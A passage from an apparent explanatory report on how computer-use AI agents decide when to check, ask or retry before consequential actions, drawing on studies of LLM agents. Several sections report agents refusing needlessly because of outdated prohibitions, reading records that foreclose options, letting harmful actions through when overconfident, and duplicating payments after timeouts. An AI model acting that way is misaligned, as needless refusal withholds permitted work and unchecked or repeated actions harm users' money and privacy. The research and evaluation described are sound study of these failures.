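where *V*_MDP is the value for an agent that can always see the true state. The formula allows for doubt about the present state but assumes that all doubt will vanish after one step, whatever the agent does. Since every action appears to bring full knowledge, a check gets no credit for providing it.

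This flaw is easy to miss with the standard numbers. At even odds, an agent using QMDP still listens, because losing 1 is better than an expected loss of 45 from opening a door. It also opens a door at the same point as the best policy, after a lead of two. But suppose the agent can also wait, which loses nothing and reveals nothing. QMDP treats the state as fully known after either waiting or listening, so waiting scores 1 higher and the agent waits forever. The listening policy would have earned an average of about 4 per door.

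On the trial page, reloading is the equivalent of waiting. With *p* at 0.1 and a loss of 120, QMDP assigns an expected cost of 1.3 to checking and 0.8 to a free reload, because it assumes that the reload will also reveal whether the plan renews. It also assigns the same 1.3 to the unreliable help article as to a perfect check.

*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2014) states that actions for gathering information are always suboptimal under QMDP. The standard tiger problem shows that this is slightly too strong, but it holds whenever another action has a higher immediate reward and leaves the state unchanged. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) describes related shortcuts that lead an agent to open a door with a 50% chance of being right, even though listening would reveal the tiger's position with certainty. These shortcuts value opening the door at 100, as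 if the agent would always guess right, when the expected value is 50.

### Why exact planning is out of reach

The number of possible plans grows extremely fast with each added step. In the method Ross and colleagues describe, the planner keeps a set of conditional plans, each with a first action and a follow-up for every observation. If there are *N* plans for the remaining steps, adding one step at the front can produce up to |*A*| × *N*^|Ω| plans, where |*A*| is the number of actions and |Ω| the number of observations. The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, so the count can grow from 3 plans at one step to 27 at two, 2,187 at three, and more than 14 million at four. Most of these plans are never best for any belief, and Kaelbling and colleagues needed only five at two steps, but finding the useful ones also takes a lot of computation. Ross and colleagues report that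 exact planning is PSPACE-complete for a fixed number of steps, which means computer scientists believe no fast method can solve every case. With no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

Real software has far more possible states than the tiger problem. Twenty true-or-false hidden facts already give about a million states, and the possible screenshots are practically endless. The agent also lacks the probabilities that such a planner needs as input, so faster computers alone would not be enough.

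Approximate methods reduce the work in several ways:

- Point-based methods calculate values only for a sample of beliefs the agent might plausibly reach.
- The fast informed bound (FIB) corrects part of QMDP's error by taking account of what the next observation could reveal.
- Online methods plan a few steps ahead from the current belief only, and use a rough estimate for everything beyond.

In *Act-Then-Measure*, Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023) describe an agent that chooses its main action as if future uncertainty didn't matter, then separately calculates whether a measurement is worth its cost. They prove a limit on how much reward this shortcut can lose. They assume measurements are free of errors, so the method fits a check like opening the billing settings better than one like reading a help article that may be wrong.

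A computer-use agent can simplify further by doing the calculation only when it reaches the control that commits the user. There, it may need to consider only a few hidden facts, three or four checks, and at most two checks in a row. Wang and colleagues' gate works roughly this way. In ToolSandbox, it matched the results of an exact planner that used the same estimates. But in harder cases, with more facts and unequal checks, a version that didn't search for pairs of checks did worse than the exact planner.

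### How language models choose their checks

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests whether models check when doing so is worthwhile. In 74 of its scenarios, a model works with two partners or sources that may be wrong, and one of them may later change. The model can first pay to test either one. The instructions give all the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly. Testing was worthwhile in 42 of the 74 scenarios.

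Across those 32 scenarios, the seven models bought 108 unnecessary tests. Claude Sonnet 5 bought an unnecessary test in 29 scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In 61 of the 108 cases, no result could have improved a later decision, so the test would have been worthless even if it were free. The agent in the trial example would make the same mistake if it investigated a charge of 6 that it was willing to accept. In another scenario, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 but lowered later costs by only 0.046.

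Some models also skipped tests that were worth running. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 8 of the 42 scenarios and Qwen3.8 27B in 5. But GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the full set of 324 scenarios.

Several models overlooked information they could have gained through ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first step cost slightly more but showed how reliable a partner was. Claude Sonnet 5 took it once and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. Seven of these scenarios also had a version that offered the information as a separate audit. Sonnet bought the audit all seven times, though it had never chosen the informative step in the original versions of those seven. It seems to have recognised the value of information mainly when the information was labelled as a check.

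In a separate set of 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang told the models the exact probability of each hidden state. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six wrong decisions but got three wrong that it had previously got right, a net gain of one. Exact probabilities are therefore not enough if the model still has to work out which action follows from them.

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) examines which facts models check when they can't check them all. An agent inherits six short notes and may look up the source records of two before making a business decision. One note describes a discount that once worked. One version of this note adds that customers later left and that nobody should use the discount again, while the other has a neutral detail in place of this warning.

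Across two runs with six models, agents looked up the note's source in 20.1% and 23.1% of episodes when the note stated the constraint, and in 66.9% and 72.9% when it didn't. Random choice would pick the source a third of the time. The experiment does not establish why agents avoided checking the constraint, though they may treat a flat prohibition as settled.

In some episodes, a newer record had withdrawn the prohibition. Agents choosing their own checks still obeyed the outdated note about three quarters of the time. When the researchers replaced one of the two records an agent had chosen with the relevant one, the number of decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The agents could use the correction but mostly didn't look for it. The harm here was an unnecessary refusal, so the neglected check would have saved *K*, not *L*. The scheduling agent could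 make the same mistake if its notes warn against the trial and the vendor has since dropped automatic renewal.

Agents neglected the constraint more often when they had fewer checks. In a later experiment, they looked it up in 17.0% of episodes when they could inspect two records and 88.7% when they could inspect four. With two records, adding one sentence that told them to prefer notes that limit a possible course of action fixed most of the problem, but reminding them how recent each source was did not. The scenarios were built around one decisive note, so the results do not show how often this failure occurs in ordinary work.

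### When the probabilities and losses are guesses

Nobody knows *p* or *L* for a real trial page, but the decision often doesn't require precise figures. With a loss of 120 and the other costs as before, a perfect check is worth making for any *p* between about 0.4% and 94%. With *p* at 0.1, it is worth making for any loss above 13. The agent can be wrong by a factor of ten and still make the right choice. The less reliable help article leaves less room for error, since with a loss of 120 it is worth consulting only when *p* is between about 1.3% and 36%.

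The agent can therefore ask whether any plausible figures would change its choice. If checking is best throughout the plausible range, it doesn't need to settle on a number. If checking is best for some plausible figures and declining is best for others, it can look for a more reliable check or ask the manager.

This does not protect an agent that is confidently wrong. If it puts the chance of renewal at 0.1%, the expected loss from clicking is 0.12 and even a perfect check seems wasteful. When Wang and colleagues gave their gate the uncorrected confidence figures that came with the memories, it never ran a check and let a harmful action through in 65.8% of test cases. That share fell to 3.4% when they adjusted the figures using a tenth of the past cases in which they knew whether each memory was correct, and to zero when they used a quarter or more. Rough probabilities can be good enough,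 but they need to be based on a record of how often the agent has been wrong.

Losses are harder to correct in this way. Wang and colleagues estimated them from outcomes in simulators, and acknowledge that without one, people must set them by hand. They warn that a wrong figure shifts, without warning, the point at which the agent stops refusing and starts acting. Their simulators also leave out damage to reputation and delayed effects. On the trial page, the agent's owner might enter the annual fee as *L* and forget the colleagues whose calendar becomes visible. The calculation would then permit clicks that those colleagues would object to.

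### Fixed rules for rare, severe harms

The case for fixed rules is strongest when harm is very unlikely but severe. Suppose a click has a 1 in 10,000 chance of publishing a calendar full of medical appointments, at a loss of 20,000. The expected loss is 2, enough to justify a check that costs 0.5. If the agent puts the chance at 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is only 0.2 and it skips the check. The agent will rarely have enough experience to tell which figure is right. Even 300 harmless clicks in a row rule out only chances above about 1%, at 95% confidence.

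A person can instead decide once for all such clicks, for example by requiring the agent to read the access settings before it creates any calendar. Over 10,000 clicks, the checks would cost 5,000 and prevent an expected loss of 20,000. The calculation is the same, but the person can choose a cautious probability, and the agent doesn't have to estimate one during a task.

Wang and colleagues' gate also has fixed limits. In their main tests, it refused any action whose estimated chance of serious harm was above 5%, whatever the downside of refusing. But the estimates come from the agent itself, so an overconfident agent can still take a dangerous action. A rule that depends on something visible, such as a stored card or a button that creates a shared item, does not have this weakness.

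Fixed rules also have drawbacks. In AppWorld, agents required to run every usable check completed less than a third as many tasks as agents that always went ahead, and they still let harmful actions through in 6.3% of cases. A sensible arrangement is to make checks mandatory only for a short list of severe harms and let the agent decide when other checks are worthwhile. A mandatory check should also come with an instruction to stop or ask if the result is unclear, because an unreliable check may not justify going ahead when the possible harm is severe. Some checks can themselves do damage, so requiring them would add to the risk.

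## Choosing a check that does not itself cause harm

A good check has to distinguish between the possibilities while changing as little as possible. Clicking "Start free trial" and watching what happens would settle every doubt the agent has about the button, but it would also place the hold on the colleague's card and use up the workspace's only trial.

### Actions taken in order to learn

Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, call an action pragmatic if its main function is to bring someone closer to a physical goal. An epistemic action mainly makes thinking easier, faster or more reliable, for instance by uncovering hidden information. They studied Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into rows against the clock. A player may move a piece left and then back, which takes time but otherwise leaves the game unchanged. The player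 may have learned something worth the delay.

Maglio and Kirsh found in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* that as people got better at the game, a larger share of their moves were ones they later undid. This suggests that such detours are not only mistakes, since practice should make mistakes rarer. Counting steps is therefore a poor way to judge an agent, because opening a settings page and going straight back can be a sign of competence.

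Exploratory actions leave more traces in business software than in Tetris. If the agent switches the calendar default to private and back to see what the options do, the workspace may log both changes and email the administrator.

Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan apply the idea to agents built on language models, and distinguish three modes of epistemic action:

- **Acquire** evidence the agent doesn't have, for example by opening the billing settings.
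- **Transform** evidence it already has into a more useful form, for example by turning a monthly price per member into the yearly bill.
- **Probe** the system by making something happen and observing the response, for example by creating an empty calendar to see who can open it.

Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan give the example of a Rubik's Cube. Rotating the whole cube reveals a hidden face without changing the puzzle, whereas turning one face changes it. Transforming evidence is usually the safest mode because the agent can do it without touching the live system. Probing needs the most care because, as they warn, probing a person or another agent can change the behaviour under study. For example, if the agent asks an administrator whether calendars are public, the administrator might change the default, which would make the agent's earlier notes wrong.

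They also point out that nobody can tell an action's purpose from its outward form. They recommend a log that records the pending decision, the evidence before and after the check, and what the agent expected to learn. Their paper is a proposal and includes no experiments.

### Six kinds of check

The first five checks in the table are ordered roughly by how much they can change the live system, from least to most. Asking a person changes nothing in the software but takes up that person's time.

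| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read terms, settings and account pages | Price, renewal date, default visibility | Automatic rules, and anything the vendor doesn't display | The page is out of date or describes another plan |
| Query records | Exact current values and past changes | Rules that have not yet fired | The agent lacks permission, or reads private data it doesn't need |
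| Preview or dry run | The changes the tool itself plans to make | Effects in other systems, later charges | The "preview" saves or sends something |
| Test account or copy | How the vendor's rules work in general | This workspace's settings, members and card | The copy is still connected to live email or payments |
| Small reversible trial | What this workspace actually does | Delayed effects, and effects that appear only at full scale | Notifications go out, or undoing the trial leaves traces |
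| Question to a person | That person's wishes and knowledge | Whatever that person doesn't know | The person approves without knowing about the hidden effect |

A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. Terraform, the tool in the course platform incident, can list the resources a command would delete. After the state file was replaced, that list would have included the live database, but someone would still have needed to read it. A carelessly written script may ignore a "dry run" option it doesn't recognize and run for real, so the agent should confirm that the program supports the option before relying on it.

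A test account can help the agent learn the vendor's rules, but it reveals little about the workspace's settings. It might show that trials become annual plans, but the agent would have to wait two weeks to see this unless the vendor lets testers move the clock forward. Test card numbers normally aren't sent to a bank, so using one wouldn't reveal a hold on a real card.

Before running a small trial in the live workspace, the agent needs to know that it can undo the action. A trial with an empty calendar that has a dull name probably meets Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for an exact undo. A trial with the team's real appointments may not, even if the agent deletes the calendar a minute later, because an outsider may already have seen it.

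The agent should choose the mildest check whose result could change its decision. Reloading the trial page is harmless, but it would show the same page whether or not the plan renews, so it wouldn't help the agent decide. The agent should also count any damage it expects from a check as a reason against running it.

### Settling the three hidden effects

| Hidden effect | Page or record that would settle it | If the agent can't get an answer there |
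|---|---|---|
| Annual plan | The plan and renewal date in the billing settings, together with the terms for this trial | Ask the workspace's billing administrator or the vendor |
| Calendar open to the organisation | The administrator's default for new calendars, and the workspace's access list | Create an empty calendar and read its full access list, or ask the administrator |
| Hold on the card | The vendor's payment terms, for the size and length of any hold | Ask the cardholder, or use another card with permission |

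If the billing settings show only current subscriptions, the terms of a trial that hasn't started might appear only in an order summary after the agent clicks. That click is safe only if it opens the summary rather than starting the trial. If the agent can't tell which it will do, it should look for the terms on the vendor's help pages or ask.

Unlike the settings page, the empty test calendar shows what the software does in this workspace, including the effect of any inherited permission. But the trial might create its calendar through a different route with a different default, so the test is strong evidence, not proof.

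The hold is harder to check in advance, because the bank's list of pending transactions would show it only after the click. Even if the vendor's terms give the amount, an agent working for the manager shouldn't read the colleague's bank account to see whether the hold would cause trouble, so it has to ask.

### When opening a page changes something

HTTP, the protocol browsers and servers use to communicate, classifies some request methods as safe. Varnish Cache's *rfc9110 Varnish source references* reproduces the 2022 standard, which defines a method as safe if it is essentially read-only, meaning the client neither asks for nor expects any change on the server. GET is safe in this sense, unlike POST.

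The definition concerns what the client asks for, and the server may do more. Most servers add each request to an access log, which could in principle fill the disk and crash the server. A click on an advertisement often charges the advertiser. Under the standard, both requests are still safe, and the client is not accountable for effects it didn't request. An agent trying to avoid harm still has to consider those effects, even if it wouldn't be to blame for them.

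Some sites also break the rule outright. The standard's example is an address containing "page?do=delete". The owner must block that action for GET requests, because search engines and other programs that follow links automatically would otherwise delete things. An agent that explores a site by opening every link could also delete things this way.

MDN's *Speculation Rules API*, a guide for developers who want browsers to fetch pages before the user opens them, lists everyday examples of GET requests with side effects. A request may sign the user out, add an item to a cart, send a one-time code by text message or use up one of the month's free articles. The guide's main remedies don't protect an agent that opens the page normally. A server can postpone side effects when a request is marked as an advance fetch, but an ordinary visit has no such mark. Side effects triggered by the page's scripts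 wait until the user opens the page, so an agent sets them off by opening it.

A POST request doesn't always change data, either. A site may send a search by POST to keep sensitive terms out of the web address, so a guard that blocked every POST would block some harmless lookups. An agent that works from screenshots usually can't see which request method a button uses.

Checks that only read information can also affect people. If the agent opens the manager's unread email to look for the vendor's terms, the vendor may get a read receipt and take the lack of a reply as a refusal, and the manager may overlook the message because it no longer appears as new. Many sign-in and password-reset links work only once, so an agent that opens one to see where it leads may prevent its owner from using it. An agent that opens a colleague's private calendar to test its permissions may leave an entry in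 an access log, and it also reads appointments it had no need to see.

A check can also return old information. According to MDN, Chrome keeps a prefetched page for five minutes. If an administrator makes calendars public during that time, the agent may open the settings page and still see "private". Reloading helps here, unlike on the trial page, because the new copy can differ from the old one.

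### Records that are better left unread

A single decision-maker can normally ignore free information, so having it should never make the best decision worse. This is no longer true if looking removes an option. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether language models notice this, using 60 short stories, or worlds, in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time once. Under the main rule, the agent can no longer change a fact once it has read it. The worlds are small enough for a program to calculate the best action at every step.

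In one world, a troupe can perform only if its dragon head went onto the van on Saturday and the agent sends the troupe to the correct one of two gates. There is a 30% chance that someone loaded the head, but the agent can go back and load it. A public notice names the correct gate. An agent that reads the notice and then loads the head always succeeds. If the agent first looks at a photo that shows whether the head stayed in the hall, its chance of success falls to 30%, because 70% of the time it sees the head still there and can no longer move it.

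Thirty worlds contain a record like this photo. In 15 others, the agent must read a particular record to act well. In the last 15, a record fixes a fact but is still worth reading. So an agent can't do well just by reading less. Each model played every world 12 times under each set of instructions. The table gives percentages for the 30 worlds with a harmful record, where the best policy would have succeeded 91% of the time.

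| Model | Read the harmful record | Succeeded | Read it when notes named what each record fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4 | 89 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28 | 82 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39 | 76 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56 | 67 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72 | 45 | 81 |

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet seem to have understood the rule. After a harmful read, Haiku and Luna almost never tried the change they had just made impossible. Sonnet sometimes did, but usually predicted that it would fail. But they failed to apply the rule before reading. In one story, Haiku had the facts to work out that acting at once would succeed 60% of the time and reading first only 30%, but it didn't compare the two.

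A one-sentence reminder that reading can make some changes impossible reduced harmful reads, especially when it was attached to every record. Adding it to the general rule removed about a third of Luna's harmful reads and half of Haiku's and Sonnet's. Attaching it to every record cut the rate of harmful reads to 3% for Haiku, 6% for Luna and 1% for Sonnet. Harmless records carried the reminder too, so the models still had to work out which record to avoid. They still read useful records at least 95% of the time. The reminder did not help GPT-4o-mini, a much older model.

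The time-travel rule is artificial, because reading a billing page doesn't fix its contents and real software rarely shows the consequences of a read in advance. The percentages also changed when Zhang reworded the rule, so they don't show how often agents do damage by looking. Agents probably make the same mistake in real software, assuming a read is harmless and recognising its consequences only afterwards.

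The result also suggests putting a warning next to the link or tool it concerns. For example, a mail tool could label a link "works only once". Zhang proposes such warnings for tool descriptions but did not test them, and mentions another benchmark in which similar hints had no measurable effect.

### Learning the rules by experiment

An agent may be unsure how a system behaves and find no page that describes it. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025) introduces an agent called InfoSeeker that experiments before it plans. A language model first proposes actions meant only to test its assumptions. The agent carries them out, and the model summarises the results and plans the task. If the plan fails, the cycle starts again.

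They tested it on simulated tasks with hidden changes. For example, a robot arm might always land a fixed distance from where the agent sent it, or the command "left" might move a robot right. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed within 100 steps, with the best of four other planning methods for comparison.

| Hidden change | InfoSeeker, Gemini Flash 2.0 | Best other method | InfoSeeker, GPT-4o | Best other method |
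|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm is off by a fixed amount | 80 | 6 | 22 | 12 |
| Robot's directions are swapped | 46 | 18 | 44 | 8 |
| Paint tubes have wrong labels | 14 | 6 | 36 | 10 |
| Paint container is already dirty | 80 | 60 | 78 | 76 |
| Unknown inventory, one stack of blocks | 62 | 22 | 34 | 20 |
| Unknown inventory, several stacks | 34 | 36 | 26 | 50 |

The paper's headline gain of 74 percentage points comes from the robot arm with Gemini. Most other gains were smaller, and InfoSeeker did worse than the best competing method on the task with several stacks. Still, making experiments a separate step seems to have helped more than warning about the uncertainty did. On the single-stack task with Gemini, the best of the other methods reached only 28%, even though Fang and Ke gave them the same description of the uncertainty.

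These results come from old models, and from simulations where an experiment mainly uses up steps. The agent can move the arm to learn how it behaves. In the shared workspace, experimenting with invitations would send real emails, so to use the same strategy, the agent would need a test copy or an action it knows it can undo.

### Checking an action before it runs

Software can also inspect a proposed action without running it. In *Look Before You Leap* (September 2026), Althoubi tested such a checker on 9,930 commands for 482 command-line tools. The checker tests whether the command is well formed, whether the program exists, and whether the program's help text lists the options used. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. Skipping one ambiguous type of option lowered the false-alarm rate to 7.0% without missing more errors. Once the checker had stored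 a tool's options, a check typically took under three milliseconds.

The same paper covers 640 edits to program files. After the file had shifted by one line, 99.1% of edits that named line numbers went wrong silently. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace either worked or stopped with an error. A click aimed at screen coordinates can go wrong in the same way as a line-number edit if the page has moved, so the agent should first confirm that the button at that position is still the one it chose.

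These checks use few resources and have almost no side effects, but they only establish that the agent can carry out the action as written. Althoubi states that they can't catch a valid command with a harmful effect, so Terraform's "destroy" command would have passed. Althoubi recommends combining them with other safeguards, because rollback starts only when somebody notices an error, and a second model that reviews each action can make mistakes. Althoubi tested the checks on artificial errors, so the detection rates may differ for mistakes that agents actually make.

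In *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (November 2026), Oh, Heo and colleagues went further and checked whether an action fits the facts. Their system, BlackSwan, holds back every action that would change something. The agent states what the action should achieve, then lists specific ways it could be wrong. It finalizes this list before looking for evidence in past observations and new read-only actions. If it confirms any of the listed problems, it drops the action and drafts another.

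Suppose a user asks an agent to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent could confirm the total and guest list and still charge someone who cancelled by message. It would be more likely to find that message if it looked for reasons the charge might be wrong.

On 417 difficult tasks in AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday apps, an agent based on Qwen3.5-27B completed 84.7% with BlackSwan and 58.4% without it. A rival method that looks for evidence in favour of each action reached 63.5% when the BlackSwan researchers reimplemented it and 69.8% in its original paper. BlackSwan also made 26% fewer unwanted changes than the reimplemented method. On WebShop, a simulated online store, BlackSwan raised the success rate from 38.1% to 50.8%.

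In a further comparison, with the model's extended reasoning switched off, the agent scored 81.6% when it looked for faults from a list fixed in advance and 76.0% when it looked for confirmation from such a list. Without a fixed list, both approaches scored about 73%. This suggests the method works because writing the doubts down first stops the agent from raising only those it can easily dismiss. But with three of the four models tested, BlackSwan cost between 1.5 and 9.4 times as much as the plain agent.

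BlackSwan's default is dangerous for consequential clicks. If read-only checks can neither confirm nor dismiss a suspicion, Oh and colleagues mark it as deferred and let the action proceed. That makes sense for a possible network failure, which only shows up when the agent acts. But BlackSwan would also allow the click if the agent couldn't find out whether the trial places a large hold on the card. The agent should stop or ask when a doubt about money or access remains unresolved.

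### Asking the user

Answering a question takes the user's attention, so an agent also needs to decide when to ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called REVOIR. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates answers to each candidate question to estimate the question's value of information. The agent asks only if this value exceeds the burden of the question and answer.

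On a test of household tasks with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It even beat a policy of always asking by about six points. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions as they reasoned more.

REVOIR also compares asking now with letting the user correct the agent later. If the user can easily correct a mistake, the agent often doesn't need to ask. That reasoning applies to the name of a new calendar, which the manager can change at any time, but not to the calendar's audience, because a later correction can't fully reverse a mistake there.

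Nguyen-Hien and colleagues address uncertainty about what the user wants. The manager can say whether an annual plan is acceptable but may not know whether this trial leads to one. To learn hidden facts, the agent has to ask whoever is likely to know them. The administrator knows the calendar default, and the cardholder knows whether a hold of 150 would cause trouble.

Developers already build confirmations into their agents. OpenAI trained Operator, a browsing agent released in January 2025, to ask before steps such as placing an order or sending an email. Anthropic's early guidance on computer use advised developers to have a person confirm financial transactions and agreement to terms of service. Both companies may have changed their rules since. A rule based on recognisable purchases could miss "Start free trial", which doesn't look like a purchase.

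Even when the agent asks, its wording matters. Suppose it writes, "I'm about to click 'Start free trial'. Shall I continue?" The manager learns only the button's label and would probably say yes whether or not the trial renews, so their answer is no evidence of whether it does. The agent would be wrong to treat approval of a free trial as approval of a 2,880 charge. Grigorev's approval of the "destroy" command had the same weakness.

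A better message lists what the agent found and what it couldn't find out: "The trial becomes an annual plan costing 2,880, charged to Dana's card, unless someone cancels within two weeks. New calendars are visible to the whole company. I couldn't find out whether the vendor places a hold on the card. Should I make the calendar private and ask Dana about the card before starting?" The manager can then agree to the plan, object to who can see the calendar or send the agent to Dana, and each answer changes what the agent should do next.

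## Repeating an action whose outcome is unknown

Suppose the manager accepts the annual plan and Dana agrees to the charge. The agent presses "Pay", and the page times out. The payment may have failed, it may have gone through without the confirmation reaching the browser, or it may still be in progress. The error page looks the same in all three cases. Pressing "Pay" again completes the purchase in the first case and charges Dana twice in the other two.

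*Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payment processor Stripe, advises developers to treat the outcome of a request as unknown even when the server returns an explicit error (status code 500), because the server may have carried out the operation before it failed.

### What to do after a timeout

1. Do not press the button again, and do not reload the page. If the browser reached the page by submitting a form, reloading may submit the form a second time.
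2. Look for a record of the first attempt, for instance in the tool's order history or billing settings. A pending entry on the card is weaker evidence, since it may be only a hold.
3. If there is no record, allow for delay and look again. The record may lag behind the payment, and the payment itself may not have finished.
4. Repeat the payment only with a guarantee that it can't happen twice.
5. Otherwise stop and report the outcome as unknown. Give the amount, the time of the attempt and the places already searched, so that someone can ask the vendor.

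*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) accepts two kinds of guarantee for the fourth step, and an empty order history provides neither. The first is a promise from the service that repeating the same request under the same identifier has no further effect. The second is evidence that the first attempt has ended without any effect and cannot have one later.

### Retrying, waiting and looking up compared

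Suppose the payment is 120 and the first attempt has a 30% chance of succeeding: a 20% chance that the payment is already on record and a 10% chance that it is still in progress and will go through. A duplicate charge would lose 120. Stopping costs 8 because the manager has to sort the matter out. Checking the order history costs 0.5, and waiting ten minutes costs 1. After ten minutes, nine in ten payments that were still in progress will be on record.

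| What the agent does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Pays again at once | 0.3 × 120 = 36 |
| Waits, then pays again without looking | 1 + 36 = 37 |
| Looks at once, pays again if it finds nothing | 0.5 + 0.1 × 120 = 12.5 |
| Looks at once, stops if it finds nothing | 0.5 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.9 |
| Stops without looking | 8 |
| Waits, looks, pays again if it finds nothing | 1.5 + 0.01 × 120 = 2.7 |

Waiting helps only if the agent then checks for the first payment. If it checks immediately and finds nothing, the first payment still has a 12.5% chance of going through, so paying again has an expected loss of 15, which is more than the cost of stopping. If it waits before checking and finds nothing, that chance is about 1.4% and the expected loss is 1.7.

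The best choice depends on how quickly payments reach the record, the size of the bill, and how readily the vendor refunds duplicates. With these figures, paying again after the wait is better than stopping only if at least half of the payments still in progress would have appeared by then. If the bill were 2,880, even a 1.4% chance of a duplicate would mean an expected loss of about 41, and the agent should stop. If refunds are easy to get, so that a duplicate costs only 20 in time and trouble, paying again at once has an expected cost of 6, compared with 1.7 for waiting and checking the record first.

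### How an idempotency key works

An operation is idempotent if performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once. Setting a calendar to private is idempotent, but charging a card isn't. According to AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, it is fairly simple to make an action happen at most once by sending a single request, or at least once by repeating the request until a confirmation arrives. Making it happen exactly once is harder, and the usual solution is an idempotency key.

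Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes the mechanism for programs that call its payment service directly:

1. Before the first attempt, the program creates a long random string, the key, and keeps it with the details of the payment.
2. It sends the key along with the request.
3. The server carries out the payment and saves its reply under that key.
4. If the reply never arrives, the program sends the same request with the same key. The server recognises the key and returns the saved reply without charging the card again.

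If the first request is still running when the second arrives, the server returns a conflict error. The program should then wait and try again with the same key, because a new key could start a second payment.

Suppose a colleague leaves the team between the two attempts, and the agent lowers the number of members from twelve to eleven. If the agent reuses the original key, Stripe returns an error because the details no longer match the original request. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft internet standard, proposes similar behaviour. The agent could avoid the error by using a new key, but the server would then treat the request as a new payment. The agent first has to establish that the original payment did not succeed and is not still running.

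Keys also expire. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours and may then delete them, after which reusing a key can trigger a new charge. Stripe advises against retrying after that point, with either the old key or a new one, and recommends checking the records to work out what happened. *Idempotent requests*, from the subscription billing service Chargebee, gives a window of only 30 minutes. An agent that resumes a task after an hour could therefore be within Stripe's window but outside Chargebee's.

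An idempotency key prevents a second charge, but the reply to a repeated request doesn't always show whether the first charge went through. The older version of Stripe's interface saves error replies as well as successful ones, so a repeated request may return the same error 500 even if the payment went through. The newer version tries to finish the failed work and returns an updated reply. Some payment services save only successful replies and attempt the payment again after an error.

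An agent that clicks buttons can't add an idempotency key itself. The page's code has to do that, and the agent usually can't see whether it does. One method Stripe recommends is to derive the key from the shopping cart's identifier, which would make a second click on the same cart harmless. If the page instead creates a new random key for each click, the second click makes a second payment. Without documentation, the agent should assume the button has no protection.

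### RetryBench

A retry may turn out well only because the first attempt happened to fail, so RetryBench scores each decision in every hidden situation consistent with the model's input. The model is told that a call timed out and a lookup found nothing, then makes one decision. The table shows how many times the action takes effect in each situation; the correct number is one.

| Decision | First attempt failed | Still running | Done, but not yet visible |
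|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, or leave the matter unresolved | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Declare the task finished | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first decision is right in all three. Leaving the matter unresolved never causes a duplicate, so a model that never finished a task would get a perfect score on a benchmark that counted only duplicates.

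Liu and colleagues collected 1,728 decisions in two studies of how the prompt affects these choices, using four software tasks such as publishing a release. In the first study, the prompt included the rules for keys and the original key. Some versions also included a second key that offered no protection. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original key in all 40 cases with no second key, in 39 of 40 when the second key was labeled "Alternative key string", and in 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key".

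In the other 30 "candidate" cases, Luna retried with the wrong key 11 times and left the matter unresolved 19 times. The effect persisted with new wordings. Luna reused the valid key in 27 of 120 cases when the description contained "recovery key" and in 113 of 120 when it was neutral. With the explicit disclaimer "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)", Luna never used the wrong key but reused the valid one in only 22 of 40 cases.

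GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused the valid key every time in the original four versions, so this is a weakness of one model, not of language models in general. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning, and an agent that reasons before acting might do better.

In the second study, the models were given no key and little information about how far to trust the lookup. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list of options. Terra still retried in about 80% of cases when "retry" came first, and in more than 96% otherwise. Liu and colleagues don't count these retries as errors, because the models were never told that a lookup could be out of date. But the order of the options shouldn't affect whether an agent repeats a payment, because it has no bearing on whether the first attempt went through.

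### What the model, its software and the tool's contract contribute

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested agents on whole tasks rather than single decisions, with up to 40 tool calls in the main set-up. The test environment simulates six services, including billing, email and social media. It makes calls fail in various ways and keeps a ledger of everything that actually happened. Across 25,930 runs, Li varied the model, the harness (the software that runs the model and passes on its tool calls), the tool's contract and the recovery policy. The contract is what the service promises about its calls, such as whether it accepts keys and how soon a lookup shows a change. The recovery policy is the extra instructions or software for handling failed calls, such as automatic retries.

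In some failures, an immediate lookup can reveal what happened. In the simplest of these, the action had succeeded and only the confirmation was missing. The six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of these runs, because they almost always checked first, while two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. After a misleading error 500, the rates were 8% for the stronger models and 47% for the weaker ones.

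In other failures, an immediate lookup cannot help. When a request timed out but took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, the six strongest models duplicated it in 56% of runs because they looked, found nothing and tried again. When the network delivered one request twice, the same models ended up with duplicates in 74% of runs. The agent saw an ordinary success message, so only a key sent in advance could have prevented the duplicate.

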